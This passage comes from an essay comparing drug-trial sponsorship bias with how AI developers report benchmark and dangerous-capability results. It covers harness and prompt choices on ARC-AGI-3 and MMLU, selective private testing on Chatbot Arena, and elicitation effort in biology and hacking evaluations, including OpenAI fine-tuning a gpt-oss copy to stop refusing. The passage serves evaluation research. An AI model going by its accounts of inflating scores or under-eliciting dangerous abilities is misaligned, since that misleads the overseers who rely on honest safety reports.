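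Oostrom measured the share of missing trials among those registered from 2006 to 2010, when the sponsors' advantage in published trials had mostly gone. Missing trials create an advantage only if companies withhold failures more often than successes, and in those years they may have left good and bad results unpublished alike. Nobody has a register from which to count the missing trials of the 1980s and 1990s, when the advantage was large.

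The calculation also assumes that the hidden trials resemble the 77 trials. In the 77, a drug did about 0.18 standard deviations worse when it was sponsored than when it was not, the reverse of the pattern in published trials. This is good evidence that companies held back trials where their own drugs did badly. But adding enough copies of such trials will always eliminate the sponsors' advantage, and counting the 77 trials 19 times adds no new information. Oostrom describes the calculation as "a back-of-the-envelope exercise" with large standard errors.

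Selective publication is still the best-supported explanation for the advantage she found. The 20% fall does not depend on a guess about hidden trials, but it is surely too low, since more than 77 must exist. Around half seems more plausible than 90%.

### What the 4% leaves out

Oostrom's estimate for trial design is much smaller. She recorded seven features of each treatment group: number of patients, trial length, dose, how ill the patients were at the start, how many dropped out, their average age and the share of women. She then used these features to predict how well each drug would do. The predictions were better for sponsored drugs by 0.006 standard deviations, which is 4% of the sponsorship effect.

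The 4% is weak evidence that even these seven features did not matter. Its 95% interval runs from −38% to 45%, so the features could explain nearly half of the sponsors' advantage, or sponsors could have chosen features that worked against their own drugs. The dose was also missing for 23% of the groups and the share of women for 45%. She filled these gaps with averages, which can hide a real difference.

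Her method also doesn't measure the design choices that matter most in the earlier cases. It compares only trials of the same pair of drugs, so it can't count any advantage that a company gains by choosing a weak comparator. If Pfizer had tested an antidepressant against a drug as poor as nystatin, she would have compared that trial only with other trials of the same two drugs. This restriction helps isolate the funder's effect, but it leaves out one of the sponsor's main choices.

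She also uses the same outcome for every trial of a given drug type, whatever the paper emphasised. For antidepressants it is the share of patients who responded, and for antipsychotics it is the change in a standard symptom score. For Study 329 she would have used the response rate, not the outcomes that the researchers added. Her method therefore doesn't capture changes of outcome. Turner's comparison does, and such changes account for about 40% of the exaggeration in it.

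Her data did not include some other choices, such as how fast doctors raised the dose, how closely they monitored patients, and whether the patients had already tried one of the drugs without success. Her estimate also could not capture the effect of non-inferiority margins, because they do not change the response rate.

Her appendix contains some evidence that companies tended to test their drugs against less effective treatments, which can include a placebo. When she follows each drug across all its trials, without requiring the same comparator, the comparison treatment is on average 0.13 standard deviations less effective in trials sponsored by the drug's maker. The estimate is statistically significant and not much smaller than the sponsorship effect itself.

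Another result in the appendix counts against adding 0.13 to 0.17 and concluding that design matters almost as much as everything else combined. If weak comparators made sponsored drugs look better, the sponsors' advantage should grow when she stops matching the comparators, but it only goes from 0.17 to 0.18. The intervals are wide enough to allow for a moderate increase, and the two analyses weight the trials slightly differently, so this result doesn't rule out an effect from the choice of comparator.

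How much of the sponsors' advantage comes from design and how much from publication therefore depends on what a researcher holds fixed. When both drugs and the outcome are fixed, selective publication probably explains more of the advantage than dose, trial length or the mix of patients does. Oostrom's 4% can't be applied to the higher rate of favourable results in the Cochrane review (a ratio of 1.27), because companies in those trials were also free to choose the rival drug and the outcome.

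## Prompts, test software and rival models in AI developers' benchmark tables

Drug researchers can rarely afford to repeat a trial with only one design choice changed, but AI testers often can. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model, the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on the same benchmark, 62.7% with one harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with another.

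### One model with two harnesses

The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to explore and work out the goal (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026). The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with human players, so a model that finishes a game but takes many more actions than they do loses points.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and uses compaction, which summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off the oldest part.

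If Astra works out that a red tile opens a blue door, the Provider Adapter keeps Astra's reasoning available for the next move. The Standard harness keeps that reasoning only if Astra wrote it in its notes.

ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points | Cost with Standard | Cost with Adapter |
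|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |

At equal reasoning effort, Astra scored 36 to 81 percentage points higher with the Provider Adapter than with the Standard harness. It scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so noise may partly explain why "low" effort did worse than "none" on the Standard harness. But noise can't explain such large gaps between the harnesses at all six effort levels. The same policy caps a run at $10,000, and every Astra run in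 the table cost more than that.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Its table compared that score with 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, from rival developer Anthropic. Both lower scores came from the Standard harness. A footnote disclosed that Astra ran with OpenAI's harness, which "changes two settings to better match real-world performance", but did not mention that the other models ran without it.

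Astra's lead over Sol in that table is 92 points. On the Standard harness it is 55, so the harness accounts for about 40% of the lead in the table. The lead over Opus 5 falls from 70 points to 33. That 33-point lead still compares Astra's best result from six effort levels with Opus 5's result from one. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 was tested only at High because the testing window was short. Astra scored 54.8% at High, a lead of 25 points, though the two companies' High settings may not be equivalent.

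Astra was therefore well ahead however the results were interpreted, but the mixed comparison made a large lead look overwhelming. That comparison also spread to news coverage. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness, much as later medical papers repeated voriconazole's kidney results without the cut-off.

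### The case for each harness

OpenAI had argued for its settings five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its researchers were puzzled that Sol did so badly at simple puzzle games when it had solved open problems in mathematics. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

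OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, and lets them do so in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. With the two settings on, Sol's score on the benchmark's public tasks rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. The 38.3% score is more useful to a customer who wants to know how well the product will work. Human players also remember why they made their last move, so it is not obvious that a model should have to forget.

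ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness gives models a shared interface, which allows a like-for-like comparison, and that a truly general intelligence should manage with it. A harness may also contain the engineers' solution to the test. The Decoder reports an experiment with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a handmade harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This is a good reason to ban harnesses built for particular games, but a weaker reason to ban general memory settings. Astra also got its 99.9% on tasks that ARC Prize does not publish.

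François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, made the same distinction in his reply to OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this tolerable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

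The shared interface may also have favored Claude. According to The Decoder, one point in dispute was whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older kind of connection that lacked features Claude's already had. The CATIE trial raised a similar dispute over whether a fair comparison should use equivalent doses or each drug's best dose.

A tester could defend giving every model the minimal interface, or giving every model its own developer's memory features. OpenAI's row gave Astra the memory features and the other models the minimal interface, which resembles testing a new drug at its best dose against a rival at a poor one. OpenAI had particular reason to know that the settings mattered for Sol, because it had just published their effect on that model. The 38.3% came from the public tasks, so OpenAI could not simply have put it in the same row, but it could have used Astra's 62.7%.

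TNW also mentions a harness from the chip maker Nvidia that took Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. If Nvidia built the harness for these games, Chollet's rule would exclude the result, but it still suggests that Opus 5 might have scored much higher with other software. ARC Prize now plans to report both kinds of score, with labels.

### Prompts

Developers can also gain an advantage through their choice of prompt, the text that tells the model what to do. The best-known example is Google's launch table for Gemini Ultra in December 2023, which showed 90.0% for Gemini and 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Gemini reasoned through each question 32 times, and a rule picked the most common answer if enough attempts agreed. GPT-4 answered each question once, from a prompt with five worked examples.

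Google's technical report gave both models' scores under both methods. When the models saw five examples and gave one answer per question, GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7%. When they made 32 attempts per question, Gemini led by 90.0% to 87.3%. The change of method raised Gemini's score by about 6 points and GPT-4's by about 1, which reversed the ranking. Google could have supported its claim fairly with the two 32-attempt scores. The launch table instead compared Gemini's 32-attempt score with GPT-4's one-answer score, which widened Gemini's lead only from 2.7 points to 3.6 but hid GPT-4's lead under the simpler method.

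In a milder case from OpenAI's 2026 table, Astra received an extra instruction on FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, to avoid needless test files, follow the project's conventions and write "clean, mergeable code". In a footnote, OpenAI prints the instruction, compares it to one in Codex and says nobody optimised it for the test. Astra still scored lower than Claude Fable 5 on the extended version of the benchmark, with 64.5% against 64.9%.

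### Rival models as comparators

Rival models in a benchmark table serve the same purpose as the comparator drug in a trial. OpenAI's launch table has 40 rows, and 27 of them include at least one model from another company. Astra leads in 21 of the 27, ties in one and trails in five, which OpenAI would have left out if it had wanted only to flatter its product.

All the rivals in OpenAI's table are Claude models except Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which has scores in only eight rows. Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's latest model at the time, has scores in 17. The table includes no Meta model, although TNW reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was ahead of Astra on the Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis. The table also leaves Fable 5.1 blank on the same firm's index of coding agents, where TNW reports that it had the top score of 70, against 67 for Astra.

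Some blanks in the tables have innocent explanations. A result may not have existed on launch day, and OpenAI left the Fable models out of three biology and chemistry benchmarks because the models refused most of the questions.

The rivals' scores also come from several sources. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that OpenAI usually takes them from published leaderboards and doesn't run the models itself, but the footnotes describe a more mixed practice.

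| Benchmark | Astra | Best Claude score listed | Condition in OpenAI's footnotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) | 72.6% | 70.2% | The benchmark's creators ran Claude with the official settings |
| BenchCAD (technical design) | 95.9% | 84.3% | Claude's scores include three changes to the test, described by Anthropic |
| HealthBench Professional | 63.4% | 60.9% | OpenAI ran Claude itself, with an OpenAI model as grader |
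| ExploitGym (hacking) | 42.4% | 30.4% | OpenAI lifted a six-hour limit for its own models |

These conditions don't all favour Astra. For ExploitGym, the scores listed for Fable come from Mythos, a version of the model with fewer safeguards, so it should refuse less often. OpenAI also says its models were fast enough that the time limit mattered little. But readers have to check 17 footnotes to find out whether two scores in the same row come from the same test run under the same conditions.

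Developers also compare new models with their own previous ones, and a weak score for the older model makes the advance look bigger. On a hacking benchmark built from recent software flaws, Astra scored 39.0%, about 7 times the 5.5% scored by the earlier model, Sol. According to a footnote, the 5.5% was an artefact of a limit on the number of turns, and Sol reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits, which would reduce the ratio to 3.4.

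### Scores that moved after launch

Forlini compared archived copies of the announcement and found that OpenAI had changed several scores within hours. Astra's rate on an internal hallucination test, where lower is better, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Fable 5.1's score on a set of very hard mathematics problems fell from 87.8% to 78%, rose to 83%, and was 87.8% again in a later version of the table. Some changes helped rivals, with two Claude models gaining between one and two points on the health benchmark.

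OpenAI told Forlini that most scores vary by a few points with the exact version of the model, the harness and the run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised that figures changed around the time of a launch. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, were more suspicious, and described a practice of rerunning tests under different conditions to get higher scores. They also complained that Astra's system card doesn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test.

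A draft sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which is ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The published figure of 99.9% is ARC Prize's result at High effort. OpenAI's table reports "the maximum at any effort", so the company seems to have switched from the maximum-effort score to the highest score at any effort level. The change added 1.3 points and is a small example of choosing an outcome after seeing the results. Chen suggests that companies should report what changed whenever they revise a score. In medicine, a registered protocol makes such changes visible, and a developer could likewise publish its settings before running a test.

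### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

A developer can also test many versions of a model and publish the score of only one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model. A model rated 20 points above another should win about 53% of their contests.

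"The Leaderboard Illusion" analysed two million contests involving 243 models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. It found that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon had privately tested many versions of their models there, and that the site did not require them to publish the results. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before it released Llama 4.

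Suppose that all 27 versions have a true rating of 1,300, and that each measured rating has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 10 points. Each version has a 2.5% chance of scoring more than 1.96 standard errors too high, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975²⁷, or about 50%. On average, the highest of the 27 ratings would be 2.0 standard errors above the true rating, so Meta could expect to publish about 1,320 instead of 1,300.

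If the versions really differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, equal to the standard error. Measured ratings then have a standard deviation of about 14 points, and the highest is, on average, 28 points above the mean. Luck accounts for half of that lead, or about 14 points, compared with 20 if the versions were equally good.

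LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect, putting it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also objects that a simulation showing gains above 100 points used an arbitrary amount of variation, and the simulated gain does depend on that amount. The highest score among 50 equally good versions is expected to be 2.25 standard errors too high, so LMArena's figure implies a standard error of about 5 points. With 27 versions, the expected gain would be 10 points, or about 17 if each version had only 1,000 votes.

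Singh and colleagues had also submitted identical copies of a model and got different scores. LMArena replied that the difference in the example they cited, 1,069 versus 1,054, was within the margins of error of roughly 20 and 27 points. That is a good answer to the charge that the site is unreliable, but not to the charge about selection, because a developer who picks the best of many scores benefits from this kind of error. With margins that wide, the highest score among 27 equally good versions would be 20 to 28 points too high.

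A realistic estimate is therefore 10 to 28 points. This would change the share of contests won by only a few percentage points, but *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) notes that people publicly discuss differences of 5 to 20 points between models.

Private versions only partly resemble unpublished trials. When a company hides a failed antidepressant trial, it hides evidence about the drug it sells. The 26 discarded versions are different products from the one Meta releases, so nobody needs their scores to judge it. Discarding weak prototypes is ordinary development, as LMArena argued. However, luck inflates the winner's score, which new votes can correct. If the site adds 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones, about three-fifths of the inflation remains, and it shrinks further as votes accumulate.

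New votes can't make a score reliable if the tested model is not the released one. Meta promoted a Llama 4 score that came from an "experimental" version. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model, optimised for human preference. This is closer to misreporting than to a design choice, because readers would assume the score described the model they could use. According to Forlini, Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

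The site, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Under its policy as updated on 30 April 2026, a model tested before release has only a preliminary score until enough people have voted on the public version. A developer that wants a score listed shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Developers may still test several versions privately and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had wanted every score published permanently, and suggested a limit of three private versions at a time.

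Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose that its experience there prompted the study. They also object that private testing gives large developers more of the users' questions to train on. In their experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70% raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that this test uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to human voters. Drug companies have no equivalent opportunity, because a drug can't be trained on data from its trial.

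### Developers' scores against outside runs

Outside testers can check developers' scores, and their results may match closely when both use the same test software. ARC Prize measured a score of 99.9% for Astra with OpenAI's memory features, the same score that OpenAI published.

An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had a much larger gap. In December 2024 the company claimed a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI may have used a stronger harness or more computing time, the set of problems had changed, and the released model was not the one from December. The 15-point gap therefore reflects several choices at once and doesn't show that the first score was false.

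Epoch was not fully independent either. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had paid for the development of FrontierMath, and that the funding became public only on the day o3 appeared. ARC Prize also accepts donations from AI developers, though it discloses them and states that donors have no influence over its tests. Bansal and Maini describe a sharper conflict of interest at firms that sell training data to developers and also rank their models. These firms have an incentive to design tests on which their clients do well.

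Outside testers can also get different results from a developer because they use different benchmarks. Astra beats Sol in all 38 rows of OpenAI's table that list both, though by only 0.3 points on the Intelligence Index. TNW reports that Artificial Analysis found Astra better on some of its tests and worse on others, including long-context reasoning (working with very long texts). OpenAI's two long-context rows show gains of 8.5 and 22.5 points. Both sets of results can be right, because the tests differ. But the developer chooses which tests go in its table, as a drug company chooses which outcomes to measure.

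Oostrom compared trials of the same pair of drugs with different sponsors. None of these cases offers an equivalent comparison for AI, but the closest is Sol against Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3. In ARC Prize's tests, Opus 5 scored 30.2% and Sol 7.8%. In July OpenAI ran Sol with OpenAI's own settings and reported 38.3%, 8 points above Opus 5. That reversal looks like the one between olanzapine and risperidone, but OpenAI's figure came from the public tasks and the other two did not. On the public tasks alone, the settings added 25 points to Sol's score, slightly more than Opus 5's original lead of 22.

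A single pair isn't enough to estimate the usual advantage. Researchers could collect every launch table in which the same two models appear on the same benchmark, and compare the gap between their scores when one developer publishes the table, when the other does, and when an outsider runs both models. They would have to record the harness, prompt and effort setting for each score, details that developers often give only in footnotes. They could also rerun the models while they are still on sale. Each of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 runs cost $17,000 to $50,000, which is expensive for an academic group but far less than a phase 3 trial costs.

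## How hard AI developers try when they test for dangerous capabilities

A developer wants high scores in the results table it publishes at a model's launch, but a low score on a test for dangerous capabilities can spare it costly safeguards. These tests measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The result depends on elicitation effort, meaning how hard testers try to draw out the model's abilities, much as a drug's effect depends on its dose.

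Companies that tested antipsychotics against each other chose dose ranges that could make a rival's drug look worse. An AI developer that wanted a low score would make little effort to draw out its own model's dangerous capabilities, which is more like testing a drug for side effects at a low dose. Pharmacia did the opposite in the CLASS trial when it tested celecoxib at more than the approved dose. A developer can likewise try hard to get dangerous answers from its model before deciding the model is safe.

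### What a tester can vary

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a tester has to decide whether to use the model as customers get it or a version that doesn't refuse. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, give an extreme example from OpenAI, their employer. The model, gpt-oss, has open weights, meaning that anyone can download and modify it. It scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it always refused to answer, so the score didn't measure what it knew. OpenAI then trained a copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology, and the copy outscored human experts, who got about 20%.

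Removing a model's refusals doesn't always raise its score. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) mention two tests of OpenAI's o1 in which the version with safeguards scored higher. They recommend testing both versions, because training a model to stop refusing may damage its other abilities.

The tester also decides which tools the model gets, such as a web browser, and how many tokens (short pieces of text) it may use. The model may get one attempt or a hundred, and the tester may first give it extra training on similar tasks.

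Small faults in the harness can also lower a score. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, ran two models with their developers' own programming tools for *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). To guard against such faults, it added messages telling the model how many tokens it had left and resent requests that timed out. It then looked for tasks on which these tools did worse than its usual harness, in case something was broken.

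### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If a model has a chance p of succeeding in one try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. With a 1% success rate, the chances are 10% and 39%. A developer that allows one attempt per task and reports 5% is giving an accurate figure, but someone who can keep trying is much more likely to succeed at least once.

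The formula applies to a single task, so using it with an average over many tasks can mislead. Suppose a model has a 10% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest, which again averages 5%. It will have solved about 33% of the tasks after 10 tries at each, and about 50% after 50 or more. A tester has to run the attempts, or at least report results task by task, to tell these cases apart.

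Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to gpt-oss's results on professional-level hacking challenges and estimated that it would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of them. A model with a 5% chance per try on every challenge would need about 27, so gpt-oss's chance must have been far below 5% on many of them. They add that a well-funded attacker working in private may be able to make hundreds of tries, but that needing so many would probably deter an attacker trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

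Repeated attempts also help only if the user can recognise the successful one. A hacker knows when a break-in has worked, but a novice with ten different answers to a biology question may not know which is right. Taking the most common answer does not solve this, because if a model is usually wrong, its most common answer will usually be wrong too. When Wallace and colleagues tried this on a set of multiple-choice biology questions, scores did not improve.

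*InfoOrgBench* (2026) reports a similar result on a harmless task, organising scattered information. Combining three runs by consensus or majority vote changed the average score by half a point at most. Using the answer key to pick the best of the three added 4.5 points.

### How much a larger budget changes the result

Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have measured how token limits affect models' performance, mainly on hacking tasks. They express some results as an 80% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete 80% of the time. Most figures in the table come from AISI's *More compute, more capability*, but the one for the simulated corporate network comes from a separate AISI study of seven models.

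| Test | Increase in token limit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks, leading models | 2.5 million to 50 million | Time horizon rises from about 2 hours to 14 |
| Hacking tasks, one recent model | 2.5 million to 50 million | Time horizon rises from about 40 minutes to 4 hours |
| Attack on a simulated corporate network | 10 million to 100 million | Gains of up to 59% |
| Software engineering | 1 million to 10 million | Performance rises by about 25% |
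| Mathematics and academic questions | 1 million to 5 million | Performance rises by about 22% |
| Health questions | Beyond the usual limit | No further gain |

On the hacking tasks, raising the token limit 20-fold made the time horizon six or seven times as long, mainly because longer tasks need more tokens. According to AISI, a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. A low limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety. One simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

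The 14-hour figure is uncertain. In an earlier analysis of its hacking tasks, AISI warned that its estimates of long horizons relied on only six tasks of eight hours or more. It also called its limit of 2.5 million tokens relatively low, but kept it so that it could compare models. The low limit is reasonable for tracking progress, much as ARC Prize's minimal harness is for ranking models, but results obtained under it are a poor basis for deciding that a model is safe.

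A better model can improve results more than a higher token limit. In the corporate network study, the average number of steps completed at 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for an August 2024 version of GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is almost a sixfold increase, while using ten times as many tokens raised the average by at most 59%. But newer models also gain more from a higher limit, so a limit that was high enough for last year's model may be too low for this year's. Claude Mythos Preview's performance was still rising at 100 million tokens when AISI tested it.

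AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security firm Irregular, explains how the token limit could affect a safety decision. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's illustration, a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, or about 5 points per doubling. A developer that required extra safeguards at 20% would have to add them if it tested the model at 50 million tokens, but not if it tested at 10 million, where the model would score about 17%.

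Cost is a weak reason for setting a low token limit. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, and none cost more than $60. At that average, ten attempts at each of a hundred tasks would cost about $10,000. Time may be a bigger obstacle. McCaslin and colleagues describe developers testing under intense pressure to meet commercial release dates, so a developer can put in too little effort without wanting a low score.

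Extra effort doesn't raise scores on every test. AISI found the largest gains where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program, and it cites METR results suggesting that the gains may not extend to all software engineering. In *InfoOrgBench*, setting an OpenAI model to high reasoning effort changed its average score by −1.0 points, with a 95% interval of −3.0 to 0.7. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which covers up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, found that repeated submissions helped fairly generally, while the value of a larger token limit varied by benchmark. Testers therefore have to try several kinds of effort to learn which ones help.

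### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. Such testing matters more for an open-weight model, because the developer can't withdraw it or add safeguards once people have downloaded it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and trained one copy of the model for biology and another for hacking, using OpenAI's best methods.

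In biology, scores rose substantially on many tests. Most of the gain came from removing refusals and adding a web browser, and less came from the specialised training. The copy fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It also scored below o3, an OpenAI model without open weights, on every internal test but one, where it led by one point.

The extra training made little difference in hacking. The copy did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. All the models failed every exercise in a simulated network unless they received hints. Several other methods added no more than four percentage points. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser provided useful information only 4% of the time.

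AISI's large gains from extra effort on hacking tasks don't necessarily contradict this result, because the two tests used different models and different kinds of effort. AISI reports that new models began to make productive use of much larger budgets in November 2025. Earlier models had mostly stopped improving at smaller budgets because they lost track of their progress or could not recover from mistakes. Wallace and colleagues saw similar failings in gpt-oss. Their result was probably right for that model, but a developer shouldn't assume that a newer one would gain so little from extra effort.

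OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed this work and concluded that even the specially trained copies did not reach "High" capability. In biology, OpenAI defines "High" as giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI built the model, tested it and decided whether to release it, so it had an interest in the answer. But it chose conditions likely to reveal a danger, as Pharmacia did with its high dose of celecoxib.

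Some of the comparisons also worked against OpenAI. Wallace and colleagues did not give rival open-weight models the same special training, so gpt-oss probably looked more dangerous relative to them than it was. They still found that on most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss had before that training.

The argument that gpt-oss fell short of "High" is weaker in one respect, because it relies partly on gpt-oss being less capable than o3, which OpenAI had itself placed below that level. If OpenAI underestimated o3 by testing it with too little effort, that mistake would carry over to its conclusion about gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues also accept that they may have missed some of gpt-oss's abilities, because their training data were limited and their software was simple.

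### What system cards disclose about effort

A reader can judge a low score only by knowing how hard the developer tried. McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a 28-criterion standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Like CONSORT, which they cite as a model, STREAM covers the quality of the reporting rather than the test, so a developer could comply by fully describing a feeble effort. McCaslin and colleagues also cite Merck's handling of data on rofecoxib (Vioxx) as a warning of what can happen without open reporting.

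Three of the criteria concern elicitation. The developer should report which version of the model it tested and how that version differs from the released one. It should also report which safeguards were active and whether testers tried to get around them. The third criterion is that it should list the methods it used to bring out the model's abilities, including prompts, tools and how it sampled answers. To meet this criterion in full, it must also give the token or time limits.

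In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to three system cards from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None gave full details of elicitation for any test. On their best-documented tests, the Claude card at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria and the Gemini card 5 of 19. The companies published these cards before STREAM existed, so they could not have been trying to follow it. But Reed and colleagues picked the cards because they were among the most detailed available, so other developers were probably disclosing less.

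The Gemini model card compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, a choice that resembles one made in drug trials. The comparison showed that the model had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and about the same on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six.

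The second example is a virology test in the o3 card. OpenAI used a format with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. The test's designers later ran both models on a harder version, in which a model has to pick out all the correct answers. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier version had hidden o3's progress. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and the designers published their recommendation only after the card came out, so this was not an attempt to conceal anything.

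Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to each company's safety team and considered any objections before finalising them. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may leave out details that could help attackers or that have commercial value. Wallace and colleagues say they describe their training methods only in general terms to avoid helping attackers. Reed and colleagues propose that developers give the sensitive details to an independent body, which can publicly confirm that the effort was adequate.

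OpenAI acknowledges in the o3 card that "evaluations represent a lower bound for potential capabilities". If so, a high score can establish that a model is dangerous, but a low score can't establish that it is safe unless the developer also shows that more effort would not have raised the score. The most direct way to show this is to publish results at several budgets, as AISI recommends. If scores have levelled off, a larger budget would probably add little, but if they are still climbing when the test stops, the model's true ability is higher than the reported score.

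Reporting seems to be improving. Reed and colleagues had the impression that system cards were becoming more detailed. In its work with Irregular, AISI reports that some organisations now publish their token and time limits, but not consistently.

### A randomised trial of novices in a laboratory

Even when developers try hard to draw out a model's abilities, its score doesn't show whether it would help a real person. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this. The participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Of the 153 participants, 77 were assigned to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without guidance on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a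 virus from its genetic sequence.

The primary outcome was completing three of the five tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, participants with good attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

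The trial would do well in a risk-of-bias assessment. An independent statistician randomised the participants, the assessors did not know who had used AI, and the researchers registered the primary outcome in advance and published their code. As with a drug trial, a reader also has to look at the choices that such an assessment doesn't cover.

Internet access was a sensible comparator, because anyone without AI would still have the internet. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet group. Only four of its members reported using any, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so the AI models were compared with a strong alternative.

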